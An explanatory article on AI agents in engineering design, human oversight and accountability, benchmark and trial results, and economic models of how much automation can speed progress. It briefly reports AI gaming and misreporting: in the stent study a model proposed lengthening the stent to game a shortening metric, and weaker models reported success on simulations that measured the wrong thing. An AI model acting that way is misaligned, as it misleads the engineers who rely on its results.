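# AI agents in product design and development: effects on the pace of technological progress and on human oversight

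## What does it mean to let AI agents design products?

Product development is the work of turning a need into a released product. It includes requirements, concept, detailed design, testing and approval. Engineers have long used software to draw and calculate. Companies now also give parts of the design work itself to AI agents, which write software, lay out chips and analyse aircraft parts. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, like those behind chatbots) that uses software tools in a loop, choosing its own next steps, until it reaches a goal someone has set.

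This raises the questions of how much agents speed up technological progress and whether people can still check, and answer for, what the agents produce. *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (2025), by Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues at the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, says that automated product development promises better products sooner, and so faster technological progress. It also says that growing reliance on non-human agents brings many risks, some to the quality and safety of products and some to society.

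The Jülich paper mostly concerns the second question. It leaves the opportunities aside, so it assumes faster progress rather than demonstrating it, and it describes its considerations as theoretical. It focuses on machines and devices, with or without software inside, designed by systems that work with high autonomy. In 2025 it called that future "still science fiction", but left no doubt about the direction. Pure software development is outside its scope, but it treats the high adoption of AI there as worth learning from, and much of the evidence since then comes from software.

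### From a need to a finished kettle

An electric kettle is simple enough to follow through the whole design process. Textbooks divide that process into slightly different phases. The University of Arkansas' *Design Process Overview* has five, from the search for an opportunity to production and support. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Design Overview* starts later, at concept development, and makes testing and refinement a separate phase. These differences matter little because the phases overlap and repeat in practice as the team learns more, according to *Product development*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE.

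First, someone at the manufacturer decides whether a kettle is worth making, and for whom. For example, older customers may find a full kettle too heavy to lift. That person also decides whose interests count besides those of buyers, such as retailers, safety regulators and the people who will repair the kettle. A team that overlooks one of these groups may put good design work into the wrong product.

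Next the team turns needs into measurable targets. "Light" becomes a maximum weight, and "safe to hold" becomes a maximum handle temperature and a load that the handle must bear. Targets conflict (a double wall keeps the outside cool but makes the kettle heavier), so someone must decide which matters more. The result is the specification, a written statement of what the product must do and the limits it must stay within. IEEE's test of a good requirement is whether there is a practical way to confirm that the product meets it. "The handle stays tight after 10,000 lifts of a full kettle" therefore qualifies, while "the handle feels solid" does not.

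Conceptual design comes next. The designers list what the kettle has to do, such as hold water, heat it, stop heating and pour, and look for several ways of doing each. A bare coil or a plate beneath the kettle's floor could heat the water, and a metal strip that bends in the steam or an electronic sensor could switch the kettle off. The designers combine these options into several complete concepts, score them against the targets and keep one or a few.

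In detailed design, people choose the materials, shapes and standard parts. For a kettle, they decide which steel to use, how thick it should be, and how the handle joins the body. They also decide what happens when a part fails. If the ordinary switch sticks and the kettle boils dry, a thermal cutoff can interrupt the current. The cutoff can be a one-time fuse, which someone must replace before the kettle works again, or a thermal switch, which may reset itself once it cools. Either choice is defensible, and a person has to weigh safety against a customer's annoyance at a kettle that no longer works.

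Testing then takes two forms. Verification checks that the design meets its specification, for example by lifting a full kettle 10,000 times. Validation checks that the finished product does what its users need, which the specification may have missed. A kettle could pass every verification test and still send steam over the user's hand during pouring, because nobody thought to write a requirement about steam. Once people are satisfied with the test results, they approve the release, set up manufacture and plan for repair and disposal.

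The steam example matters more when an agent does the designing, because a human designer has picked up kettles and would probably notice the problem. Göpfert and colleagues expected that automated designs may omit requirements that seem obvious to people and are hard to put into words. They concluded that relying more on AI requires a fuller specification, which means more work for people in the early phases even as their work in the later phases disappears.

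### AI agents and older design automation

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "agent" and noted that even the leading developers stress different things. OpenAI's definition emphasizes independence, with agents accomplishing tasks on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes control of the process, with language models directing their own steps and use of tools. This vagueness causes practical problems, because a system that calls a single tool and one that pursues an objective over many steps can both be called agents, though they need quite different tests. Lassiter and Bent also cite a study by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which some users were mistaken about when they had to take over from an agent.

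*DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), a study of engineering analysis at the jet-engine division of GKN Aerospace in Sweden, uses a definition close to the one given at the outset: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". For example, an engineer might ask an agent for the lightest handle bracket that will carry a full kettle. The model writes a request to a stress-analysis program. Ordinary software runs the program and returns the result, and the model uses it to pick the next thickness to try. This continues until the bracket meets the target or the agent gets stuck and hands the task back to the engineer.

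Unlike most earlier machine learning, an agent works in a loop. A conventional model makes one prediction, such as whether a bracket will crack, and stops. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, describe agents as orchestrators of computational work that split an objective into parts, call specialised tools and adjust as results come in. They add that such systems still depend on people to set their objectives, and on sound physical models and validation procedures.

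Engineers automated design long before language models. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues describe the three most common approaches in aerospace. Knowledge-based engineering systems store experts' rules and standard shapes. A kettle maker's system might include the rule that any kettle above 1.5 litres gets the wider base. Optimisation platforms link simulation programs together and search through combinations of chosen parameters, such as wall thickness and boiling time. Scripts run a fixed series of programs in a fixed order.

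All three require someone to specify in advance how the pieces connect, so unforeseen changes cause problems. If the steel supplier sends its data in a new file format, the script stops. Worse, if the supplier switches from millimetres to inches, the script may run to the end and return a wrong thickness that nobody notices. A rule-based system cannot handle a design parameter that its builders did not anticipate. Companies usually respond by adding rules or by asking an expert to patch each case by hand. Adding rules makes the system more complicated and gives it new ways to fail. Patching by hand is slow and leaves the company without a fix when the expert is away.

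An agent can inspect the new file, work out what changed and write the conversion itself. But language models are not deterministic, so the same input can lead to different responses on different days. A company that moves from scripts to agents therefore gets a system that handles more variation but is harder to predict.

The older tools can also be opaque. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues report that engineers describe even rule-based systems as black boxes because, although every rule can be read, the chains of rules grow too long to trace. Industry has also not fully switched to agents. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge in *Industrial Agentic AI* that industrial uses of agents are still at an early stage and often rely on workflows that people laid out beforehand. Some systems called agents are therefore closer to scripts that include a language model.

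### Degrees of delegation

The risk depends heavily on how much of the design work a company hands over to AI. Göpfert and colleagues reasoned that a system that alerts engineers to possible errors would presumably reduce design errors and carry little risk, while a system that develops products on its own carries high risk, some of which may be impossible to remove. Projects from 2026 include both kinds of system and some in between.

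AI's role in product design ranges from checking drawings to doing most of the design work. MechVL, a research model presented in *MechVQA* (2026), helps engineers cross-check dimensions and tolerances in mechanical drawings but leaves the design to them. At GKN Aerospace, an agent handled a single task, preparing the load data for a strength analysis of a jet-engine part, while engineers supervised and kept responsibility for the result. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote, optimised and tested the design of a computer processor, while a person set goals for each stage, approved the work and decided when to stop.

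At the far end, an agent turns a specification into a finished design. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that an agent from their company, Verkor, turned a 219-word requirements document into a complete processor layout in 12 hours. This is a company's account of its own tool. The requirements document fixed the processor's basic structure, set a target speed and named the simulator the agent was to use to check its work. People had already done the project clarification and part of the conceptual design, so even here the agent took over only the later phases of product development.

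These degrees measure how much a company has chosen to delegate, not how much an agent could do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow from capability, and grades it by the role left to the user. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) lists the five roles as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They range from ordering each small job to watching an agent that runs by itself. Ren and colleagues instead grade industrial agents by what they can accomplish, from assistance with tools up to improving themselves. An agent can rank much higher on one scale than on the other. For example, a kettle maker could use a very capable agent and still make it wait for a signature after every drawing.

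The degree of AI autonomy can also vary within a single project. Nine core contributors to *ZGCM-1* (2026), an AI model for mathematics and search, rated the autonomy of their AI tools in 11 kinds of work on a scale from one to five. Deployment engineering and the running and monitoring of experiments came out at level four, where the AI plans and carries out the work within limits that people set. The design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm came out at level two. Everything else was at level three, where consequential decisions need human approval.

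These numbers are nine people's opinions of their own workplace, and their product was software, so they may not apply to kettles. The same pattern is plausible for other products, though. A team designing a kettle, for example, would hand the 10,000 simulated lifts to an agent more readily than the choice of what kind of handle to build.

### Oversight, accountability and liability

Three terms describe what people keep or lose when they delegate design. Human oversight is people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop an AI agent's work. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to answer for a design and its consequences. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm that a product causes. The three are easy to confuse because they tend to go together in a well-run firm, but one can exist without the others.

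In May 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of Zwilling kettles whose handles could loosen and come off, spilling hot water. The recall covers about 113,440 kettles in the United States and offers a refund, according to CPSC's *ZWILLING J. A. Henckels Aktiengesellschaft Recalls Electric Water Kettles* (2026). The company had received 163 reports of loose or separated handles, including five in which the handle came off, and one report of a second-degree burn, according to Fox Business' *Popular Costco kitchen gadget recalled after fire hazard leaves person burned*. The case has no known connection with AI. Any checks before release failed to keep these kettles out of kitchens, but accountability worked at least to the extent that a named company took them back and paid refunds.

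The reverse also happens, when a regulator identifies a hazard and warns the public but no firm is willing to answer for it. CPSC warned people to stop using Sekaer travel kettles, which can build up pressure and release steam or hot liquid without warning, and reported that the seller had not responded to its requests for a recall. In August 2026 it issued a similar warning about Balbali kettles, whose importer had not agreed to an acceptable recall (CPSC, 2026). A court might well find such a seller liable, but a judgment would do little for a burned customer who could not get the seller to pay.

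Suppose an agent designed the handle joint. An engineer has an afternoon to look through several hundred drawings, then signs them. The engineer is accountable because their name is on the approval, but they had little real oversight. A test technician might be able to spot a weak joint and halt the agent, but have no duty to answer for the kettle afterwards. The manufacturer may have to compensate a customer even if both of them did everything their jobs required.

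Göpfert and colleagues, who put human control and accountability first among their principles for safer design, saw several threats to accountability. Responsibility is spread thinly when many people contribute to a product, people come to regard software faults as inevitable, and it is tempting to blame the computer instead of a company or a person. These problems predate AI, but they argued that the threat grows as tools become more complex and less deterministic, because errors become harder to trace to anything a user did. An engineer who types the wrong load into a calculator has made a mistake that can be found. But if an agent picks the wrong load from a supplier's file, halfway through a long series of steps it chose itself, the engineer who set the goal may have made no identifiable mistake.

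## How does an agent carry out an engineering task?

In the jet-engine trial at GKN Aerospace, an agent had to process a file of loads from another company, where a wrong value could easily have gone unnoticed. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues published the trial in March 2026 with the agent's instructions, the test scripts and the session transcripts, so readers can follow the agent's work almost step by step. They were testing their own method, and GKN employs the lead author.

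### A load file with four changes

The part in the trial, the turbine rear structure, sits behind the engine's low-pressure turbine and passes forces between the parts around it. The engine's manufacturer works out the forces for the whole engine, and GKN checks that its part can bear them. In the trial's scenario, a neighbouring part had changed and the manufacturer had sent 100 new load cases, each listing the forces and moments at seven connection points. The job was to turn these load cases into input files for a finite-element model, which calculates stresses by dividing the part into many small pieces. The part's shape, the model and the method stayed the same.

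The delivery differed from the previous one in four ways, and a script written for the old delivery would have reacted differently to each.

| Change in the delivery | What a fixed script would do |
|---|---|
| A different file format (YAML instead of JSON) | Stop, because it cannot read the file |
| Imperial units instead of metric ones | Finish, with wrong forces |
| Points named "left" and "right" instead of "port" and "starboard" | Finish, but the finite-element run fails later |
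| All forces along one axis need multiplying by 1.04 | Finish, with those forces about 4% too low |

With either the wrong units or the missing factor, the script would have finished with no sign of a problem. The wrong units would have been easier to catch. The new file gave forces in kilopounds, and a kilopound is about 4,448 newtons, so anyone who compared the new forces with the old ones would have seen that something was wrong. The missing factor would have caused a shortfall of only 4%, which looks like an ordinary result. The error also can't be found by reading the file, because the manufacturer had made a mistake when exporting the forces and sent the correction separately instead of sending a new file.

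The trial was easier in one respect than it appears from the table. The printed task sheet already mentioned the new file format and the 1.04 factor, so the agent had to discover only the units and the renamed points itself.

### An agent that plans and tools that calculate

In this method, the language model does the flexible work of reading documents, inspecting files, planning and writing code. The engineering calculations run in software that the company has verified and that gives the same output for the same input. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues illustrate the reason with a titanium alloy at 400 °C. Without a lookup, a model gives a strength of about 880 megapascals, which is the room-temperature value. A model that queries a materials database gets the correct value, 620 megapascals. An engineer who used the first figure would overestimate the alloy's strength by about 40%.

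The agent was Claude Code, an Anthropic program that works inside an engineer's usual editor, and it ran on the model Claude Opus 4.6. In about a page of standing instructions, the researchers told it to follow GKN's design practice (the company's written procedure for this analysis) in the right order, flag any skipped step, show its reasoning and leave the final decisions to the engineer.

Two engineers at GKN then did the same task. Engineer 1, who had used such agents before, spent ten minutes with the material and then asked the agent for a plan. The agent read the task sheet, fetched the design practice from a document server and looked through the previous analysis and the new files. Less than two minutes later it presented a seven-step plan that dealt with all four changes, and the engineer typed "yes".

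The agent then read the manual of the load-processing tool and wrote and ran an 85-line script that used it. The script renamed the points, multiplied the forces by 1.04, and called the tool to convert the units and select the load cases that produce an extreme value at some connection point. This left six of the 100 cases, and the script wrote an input file for each. Finally, the agent opened the results, went through the steps of the design practice and warned that the new loads exceeded the old ones, in one case by about 30%, which could reduce the part's safety margins.

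All this took the agent about four and a half minutes. The engineer spent another six minutes reading and checking the script and the results before accepting them.

Verified tools do not guard against every mistake in such a process. The script that the agent had just written multiplied the forces by 1.04 outside the verified tool, and the tool would have processed uncorrected forces in the same way. Catching a mistake in that step depended on the engineer who read the script.

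Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026), in *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*, suggest the same split for chemical plants, in which agents propose changes, fixed tools check them and engineers authorise them. They want several layers of automatic checks. The simplest would confirm that a file is well formed. Others would confirm that a valve on the diagram also exists in the 3D model, that mass and energy balance, and that hazardous equipment stands far enough apart. If a pipe failed a check because it crossed a walkway, the agent would reroute it and the check would run again. They admit that some qualities are hard to write down as rules, such as a neat piping layout that is easy to maintain. They propose this system but do not demonstrate it, and Demeyer founded a company that develops such software.

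### Delegating everything or going step by step

Engineer 2 had no experience with such agents and asked for one small step at a time: converting the file, reading it, changing the units, and renaming the points. The engineer personally ran the scripts, eight times in all, and looked at each result before going on. The session lasted 22 minutes.

Both sessions ended with the same load files, but Engineer 2's session nearly produced wrong ones. The engineer thought the work was done and asked the agent to check it against the design practice. The agent found three departures: the output included a connection point it should have left out, another point had the wrong name, and nobody had compared the new loads with the old. The agent fixed all three. The engineer asked for a final check, and the agent reported that the work now covered every processing step in the design practice. The engineer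 remembered the 1.04 factor only after that report.

The agent's report was accurate but incomplete, and an engineer relying on it alone would have accepted forces that were 4% too low. The factor was in the task sheet, not in the design practice, and the published summary of the session does not show the agent opening the task sheet. Engineer 1 had started by giving the agent that sheet, so in this case delegating the whole task was not the riskier approach. It mattered more whether the agent had the right document and, if it did not, whether a person remembered what was in it.

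Pradas-Gómez and colleagues draw a more optimistic lesson from Engineer 2, who came to understand the task while supervising it. They expect agents to take over work that requires skill with file formats and tool commands, but think engineers must keep judging whether a result makes physical sense. They fear that companies under deadline pressure will not set aside time to develop that judgement, and that supervisors may lose skills they once gained from routine work.

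They also worry about what kind of job will remain for engineers. In software engineering, they see early signs that supervising agents exhausts people. People lose the small problems that were satisfying to solve, have less contact with colleagues, and are left with checking that is more intense but hollow. Two short sessions cannot show whether this would happen at GKN, and both engineers found the agent's actions easy to follow. The researchers think the outcome depends on how companies set up the work. They cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that tools designed to amplify people's abilities can preserve both productivity and satisfaction.

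### What ten successful runs prove

Language models are not deterministic, so one good session proves little. The researchers therefore ran the agent ten times on the same task, changing nothing between runs, and all ten runs passed. For a run to pass, its final load values had to match Engineer 1's results, which a company expert had checked, and a language model had to confirm that the script handled all four changes. That model was Opus 4.6, which the agent also used, and Schweidtmann and Demeyer warn that a reviewer built on the same model as the designer is not truly independent. However, the comparison of load values did not depend on the model, and the expert reviewed each of the model's verdicts and agreed with them.

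How reliable does that make the agent? Suppose it succeeds with probability p on each run, independently of the others. It then passes k runs in a row with probability p^k. An agent that succeeds half the time would pass ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so ten passes make it very unlikely that the agent is that bad. At 95% confidence, one rules out every value of p that would have given the streak less than a 5% chance. The lowest value that survives solves p^k = 0.05, which gives

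p = 0.05^(1/k).

For k = 10 this is 0.74, so ten passes out of ten show, with 95% confidence, that the agent succeeds at least 74% of the time on this task. The agent might be perfect, but it might also fail in about one run in four. At the same confidence level, showing 90% reliability takes 29 straight passes, and showing 99% takes 299.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues borrow these thresholds from aerospace materials, where engineers need a strength that 90% or 99% of samples exceed, again with 95% confidence. They recommend much less testing for agents than these thresholds require. They suggest three runs during development, which by the same formula show a reliability of only 37%, and at least ten before deployment, with more for critical tasks or more autonomous agents. They justify this by pointing out that an engineer still reviews every output. This is reasonable, but it makes safety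 depend largely on the same supervision that they fear will exhaust people.

Even 299 passes would be evidence about only this one scenario. The language model's output varies randomly between repeats, but the file, the task sheet and the four changes are identical. If the next delivery used a different coordinate system and the agent always overlooked the difference, no number of repeats of the old scenario would reveal this. The trial samples only one scenario, so k = 1 in the formula, which gives a lower bound of 5% even on the generous assumption that the researchers picked the scenario at random.

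They therefore expect companies to need hundreds of test scenarios, and to repeat them whenever the model, instructions, tools or design practice changes. Running 200 scenarios 29 times each would take 5,800 runs per update, which is feasible only if software does most of the marking. Other researchers test more scenarios but repeat each less often. *MarkovSim* (2026), which presents an agent for physical simulations, calls single runs unreliable indicators of capability and reports three runs on each of six problems.

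The trial was also limited to two engineers, one task and one model, and the agent worked only with text and data, not shapes. The agent also needed good written procedures. GKN's documents had gaps that experienced engineers filled from memory, and the researchers had to add the missing steps while developing the agent. The ten passes were therefore partly due to the people who wrote down what the agent needed to know, and a company with poorer documents would have more of that work to do.

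### Agents that produce geometry

Much mechanical design takes place in computer-aided design (CAD) software, where an agent has to get shapes right as well as numbers. A good CAD model is parametric, meaning that when an engineer changes one dimension, the features that depend on it adjust.

In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on cases from engineering practice. Working from engineering drawings, it produced valid solid parts in six of eight cases. Three of the eight involved several parts that had to fit together, and only one of those fit together properly. All 12 CAD models it made from written descriptions met the listed requirements, but some had faults that the requirements did not cover: gaps where parts should have joined, or drive components that could not transmit motion.

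Producing models that an engineer can edit later was harder still. Zou and colleagues had Astra rebuild 11 existing parts as parametric models. Only six were valid enough to test, and 52 of 60 changes to their dimensions worked. Four of the 11 models passed every test. In one failure, making a housing deeper filled in its holes. Astra checked and revised its own work throughout, but some revisions made the errors larger. The slowest case took 3 hours and 41 minutes.

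*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) measured the gap between a shape and a usable part on a larger scale, though with older models and one attempt per task. Eight models wrote 2,400 programs for new parts. Of these, 1,030 produced a valid solid, but 58% of those solids failed at least one engineering or manufacturing requirement. The models did much better at changing existing parts. The best one made 72% of the requested edits correctly but met the full requirements for only 30% of new parts. Some errors appeared only when a dimension changed. For example, one program wrongly tied the position of the bolts to the radius of a flange. The stress software ran at every size without reporting an error, but at the smallest radius the stress was three times that in the reference part.

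Newer models do better, although the scores are not directly comparable. In *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, Chen, Xia and Mao (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score of the systems they tested, 61% over 100 tasks. It averaged 85% on the tasks that start from an engineering drawing. The scores give partial credit, so 85% does not mean that 85% of the parts were right. Chen, Xia and Mao work for gNucleus AI, which runs the benchmark.

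How an agent controls the software also matters. *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu et al., 2026) tested agents that operated a CAD program as a person would, from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. The best agent completed 17.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 87% for a human expert, and no agent solved any of the 20 tasks on machining, finite-element analysis or technical drawings. These were older models, such as GPT-5.4. In a smaller test, letting agents write commands instead did not help much. They saved a file more often, but it usually had the wrong internal structure, so an engineer could not properly edit it.

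Whole assemblies are difficult because a single misplaced part spoils the result. *AssemblyWorld* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents finished parts and asked them only to put them in the right places. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, placed 81% of parts correctly but completed only 59% of the assemblies, and 55% of the industrial ones. Results are weaker when an agent also has to model the parts. In *RealCADBench* (2026), an agent with the older GPT-5.5 produced a working program for all 25 assembly tasks, but the overlap between its surfaces and those of the reference designs was only about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

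The most impressive result with geometry comes from a set-up like GKN's. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, asked GPT-6 Astra to improve a magnesium stent, a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. The agent wrote files that could set about 1,650 dimensions. Fixed software then built the shape, divided it into a mesh, simulated its expansion and scored it. Within 15 simulations of about two hours each, the agent reduced the strain in the most strained bends by 32%, and the language model cost $19. Tosca, an established industrial optimisation program, achieved a 10% reduction from the same starting design with the same number of simulations. Starostina and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might get more out of Tosca with different settings.

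They also tested whether the agent used the simulation results or relied on general knowledge about stents. In some runs, they secretly shuffled the strain values between the bends. In 14 of 18 predictions, the agent followed the shuffled values when predicting where strain would be high, so it was using the results.

Part of the improvement remained in a more detailed simulation that the agent had never seen. An earlier design by the agent, which was 25% better in the quick simulation, was 14% better in the detailed one, and its most damaged spot had 63% less damage. But that stent also needed about 16% more force to compress onto its balloon, and some neighbouring bends touched when it was fully compressed. The score did not measure either problem.

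Starostina and colleagues chose to have humans set up the simulations. When they let six language models write the set-up for a simple bar, the weakest models accepted simulations that measured the wrong thing and reported success. The researchers also had to define the design limits carefully. A stent should not shorten much as it expands, but in early trials GPT-6 Astra proposed lengthening the whole stent, which lowers the percentage shortening without any real improvement, so they set the limit in millimetres.

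## How far could automated design speed up technological progress?

Speeding up one step of a project can shorten the project by at most the time that step used to take. Suppose a new kettle takes 50 weeks from idea to release, and detailed design accounts for 20 of them. An agent that does detailed design ten times faster cuts those 20 weeks to two, so the project takes 32 weeks and is about 1.6 times as fast. An agent that designed instantly would save only two more weeks, for a speed-up of 1.67, because the other 30 weeks of work would remain.

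Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

However large s gets, the result stays below 1/(1 − p). For the kettle, p is 0.4 and the ceiling is 1.67.

The law describes a fixed job with fixed steps, but a company with a very fast designer could also change the job, for example by comparing more designs or moving money from design to testing. Technological progress also builds across products, because each one adds to what the next team knows. Economists have built models of research that allow for some of this.

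### Four stages that multiply

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: generating a question, an idea, a design and a test. Their running example is a team looking for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. The question might arise when someone notices that no known drug acts on the protein. At the idea stage, the team narrows the search to a family of molecules and defines success. It then proposes particular molecules at the design stage and tests whether they bind.

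Each stage has its own productivity. For questions, it is the chance that the team comes up with one in a given period. For ideas, it reflects how often a combination of existing ideas is worth pursuing. For designs, it is the chance that a proposed candidate passes its test, and for testing it is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time. Multiplying these gives the productivity of research as a whole:

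research productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests.

Multiplying that by the number of scientists gives the rate at which the stock of knowledge grows. Doubling the productivity of any stage doubles this rate, but if any stage's productivity is close to zero, the rate stays close to zero too.

Better design can speed up progress only so much, even though a product of four numbers has no obvious ceiling and so looks more hopeful than Amdahl's law. The productivity of the design stage is the probability that a candidate passes its test. If one candidate in 50 passes now, a perfect design tool can improve the stage at most 50-fold. Every candidate would then work, and any further speedup would have to come from the other three stages.

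Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, applies the same stages to computer chips. The question stage defines what the chip is for and how fast it must be, the idea stage its architecture, and the design stage the layout of billions of transistors. In both fields, AI has so far changed the design stage most, so drug developers still have to wait for clinical trials and chip makers for fabrication.

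Agrawal and colleagues explain this with three conditions from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. AI does well when there are too many possible designs to try, a clear score to improve, and plenty of data or a simulator that can produce it. The stent redesign met all three because it had many dimensions, a strain score and simulation software. The decision to make a lighter kettle for older customers has no clear score to improve.

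They also assume that human judgement will remain indispensable in at least some stages for roughly the next ten years, though they do not rule out that AI could eventually match it. Multiplication is only one way to combine the stages, and it may be too generous because it implies that a large enough gain in testing can make up for any weakness in ideas.

### Jones's model of research tasks

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research and development (R&D) as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The machines include microscopes, centrifuges and telescopes as well as AI. In his model, three quantities determine how much AI speeds up progress: the share of tasks that machines do (γ), how productive machines are at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks (θ), which he leaves open.

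The rate of progress is proportional to a kind of average of the output r at each task:

(average of r^θ)^(1/θ).

At θ = 1 this is the ordinary average, and excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. At θ = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which behaves like the four-stage product. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest values. If two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1 and a machine then improves without limit at one of them, the ordinary and geometric means also grow without limit, but the harmonic mean only approaches 2. Amdahl's law is also a harmonic mean. Economists often express the same property as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. It equals 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 gives an elasticity of 0.5.

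Jones gives the research team a fixed budget and lets it divide the money in the best way. The team uses a machine for a task only where the machine achieves more per dollar than a person. Now suppose that machines become λ times as productive and that people keep only a share ρ of the tasks they do today. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

[λ^(−b) · s · (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1).

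Here s is the share of research spending that goes to machines today. In American and OECD statistics, labour accounts for about two-thirds of R&D spending, so Jones often sets s to one third. With θ = −1, b is one half. If the machines are infinitely productive, the first term vanishes and leaves a simple ceiling:

1 / (ρ × 2/3)².

| Share of their present tasks that people keep | Highest possible speed-up of progress |
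|---|---|
| 100% | 2.25 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 25% | 36 times |
| 10% | 225 times |

The top row describes machines that are infinitely good at everything they do today but take over nothing new. Under Amdahl's law, removing a third of the work would give a factor of only 1.5. The budget adds another factor of 1.5, because machine tasks would cost nothing and the team could spend all its money on people instead of two-thirds of it. Together, these give 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. The ceiling rises steeply further down the table for the same reason. If people keep a tenth of their current tasks, which originally took up one fifteenth of the budget, the ceiling is 15 × 15, or 225. These figures assume that the team can hire more people for the remaining tasks at the old wage, and that the new hires are useful when they arrive.

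Much of the gain from better machines also comes early. If machines become 100 times as productive at their present tasks, progress speeds up 2.04 times, and any further increase in productivity, however large, adds very little. The maximum speedup rises when machines take over more tasks. Jones calculates that if machines start out doing half of all tasks, they would have to take over roughly half of what people do now before a tenfold speedup became possible at all. If they took over 60%, they would also need to become about 100 times as productive. At 80%, a tenfold increase in productivity would be enough.

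Automating a task does not speed up progress, however, if the machine costs as much as the person it replaces. If an agent's usable drawings cost the same as an engineer's, having it prepare all of them leaves the pace unchanged. The one third of spending that does not go to labour includes laboratories, materials and instruments, which a better language model does not improve. If AI accounts for only half of the machine tasks, infinitely good AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.44 instead of 2.25.

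*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a matching limit for research on AI itself. As long as people still do some essential tasks, research capacity has a finite ceiling, however much automated labour is available. The ceiling rises when AI becomes able to do new kinds of task, whereas doing the old tasks more efficiently only brings research closer to it.

### Why the gains may fade

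The figures in the table are gains per unit of R&D spending at the moment the machines improve. In Jones's model, progress is proportional to the budget, so a company with a fourfold gain could cut its R&D spending to a quarter and still develop products at the old pace. It might well do that if its competitors were slow. But companies that earned more from better products might spend more on research, in which case progress would speed up by more than the table shows.

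Long-run gains also depend on how each advance affects the next. Jones represents this with another number, φ, which is negative if past advances slow down later ones, as when fishermen have already caught the easy fish, and positive if they speed later ones up.

For many technologies, percentage growth is the interesting measure, and it fades even when φ is zero. Suppose researchers improve a battery's capacity by 2% a year, and AI quadruples the pace. Capacity now grows each year by 8% of its original value. Once capacity has doubled, the same yearly addition is only 4% of the new value. In the model, percentage growth can rise permanently on a constant budget only if φ is at least 1. Jones cites evidence that φ is below 1 both for the economy as a whole and for computer chips.

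Much of that evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who found that it takes 18 times as much research as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* contrasts this with newer work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who examined more than four decades of data on businesses. Fort's team found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and still turn ideas into growth about as well. In their account, growth slowed because of trends that affected all firms, whatever their research produced. If that is right, the supply of ideas is less of a problem than Bloom's team thought, but many more ideas from AI might also do less for the economy. The Economic Innovation Group suspects that good ideas spread too slowly from leading firms to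 the rest.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Researchers estimate θ directly by observing how research output changes with the quality of its inputs. Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019) studied teams of scientists and inventors, comparing the citations to each team's papers or patents with its members' usual citation records. A team's result was typically close to the harmonic average of its members' records, so a star paired with a weak colleague performed much closer to the weak colleague's level. According to Jones's later summary, θ was below zero in all of the hundreds of fields studied, with a median of about −1.

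Those estimates come from differences between people, but Jones applies them to differences between machines and people, arguing that the same principles hold. That is plausible, though a weak co-author may damage a paper in ways that a slow test bench does not. If people keep 75% of their tasks, the ceiling is 2.8 at θ = −2, 4 at θ = −1 and 8 at θ = −½. If they keep only 10%, it ranges from 58 to 3,375. Jones's model is therefore fairly informative about partial automation, but its result for nearly complete automation depends mostly on θ, which nobody has measured for AI agents.

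History offers a rougher check on how much bottlenecks limit progress. If they were weak, a huge improvement at one important task should already have caused an explosion of progress somewhere. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2026) points out that the computation a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17 in five decades. Over the same period, average productivity in the economy roughly tripled. Economists can now run in seconds a statistical analysis that would take a lifetime by hand, yet their understanding of the economy does not seem to advance thousands of times faster.

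These comparisons support a low θ, but they all involve machines, such as telescopes, that do a narrow range of work. An agent that plans, calculates, writes code and drafts reports might take over many tasks, and in Jones's model, automating many tasks matters far more than doing one of them extremely well.

Jones would like AI researchers to measure how performance on individual tasks affects a whole project. They could break a real project into tasks, record how well and at what cost people and AI do each one, and then deliberately do some tasks worse or better to see how the project changes. Most benchmarks instead report the average share of correct answers. A high average can hide a failure that ruins the whole project, just as a rocket may not fly even if 98% of its parts work.

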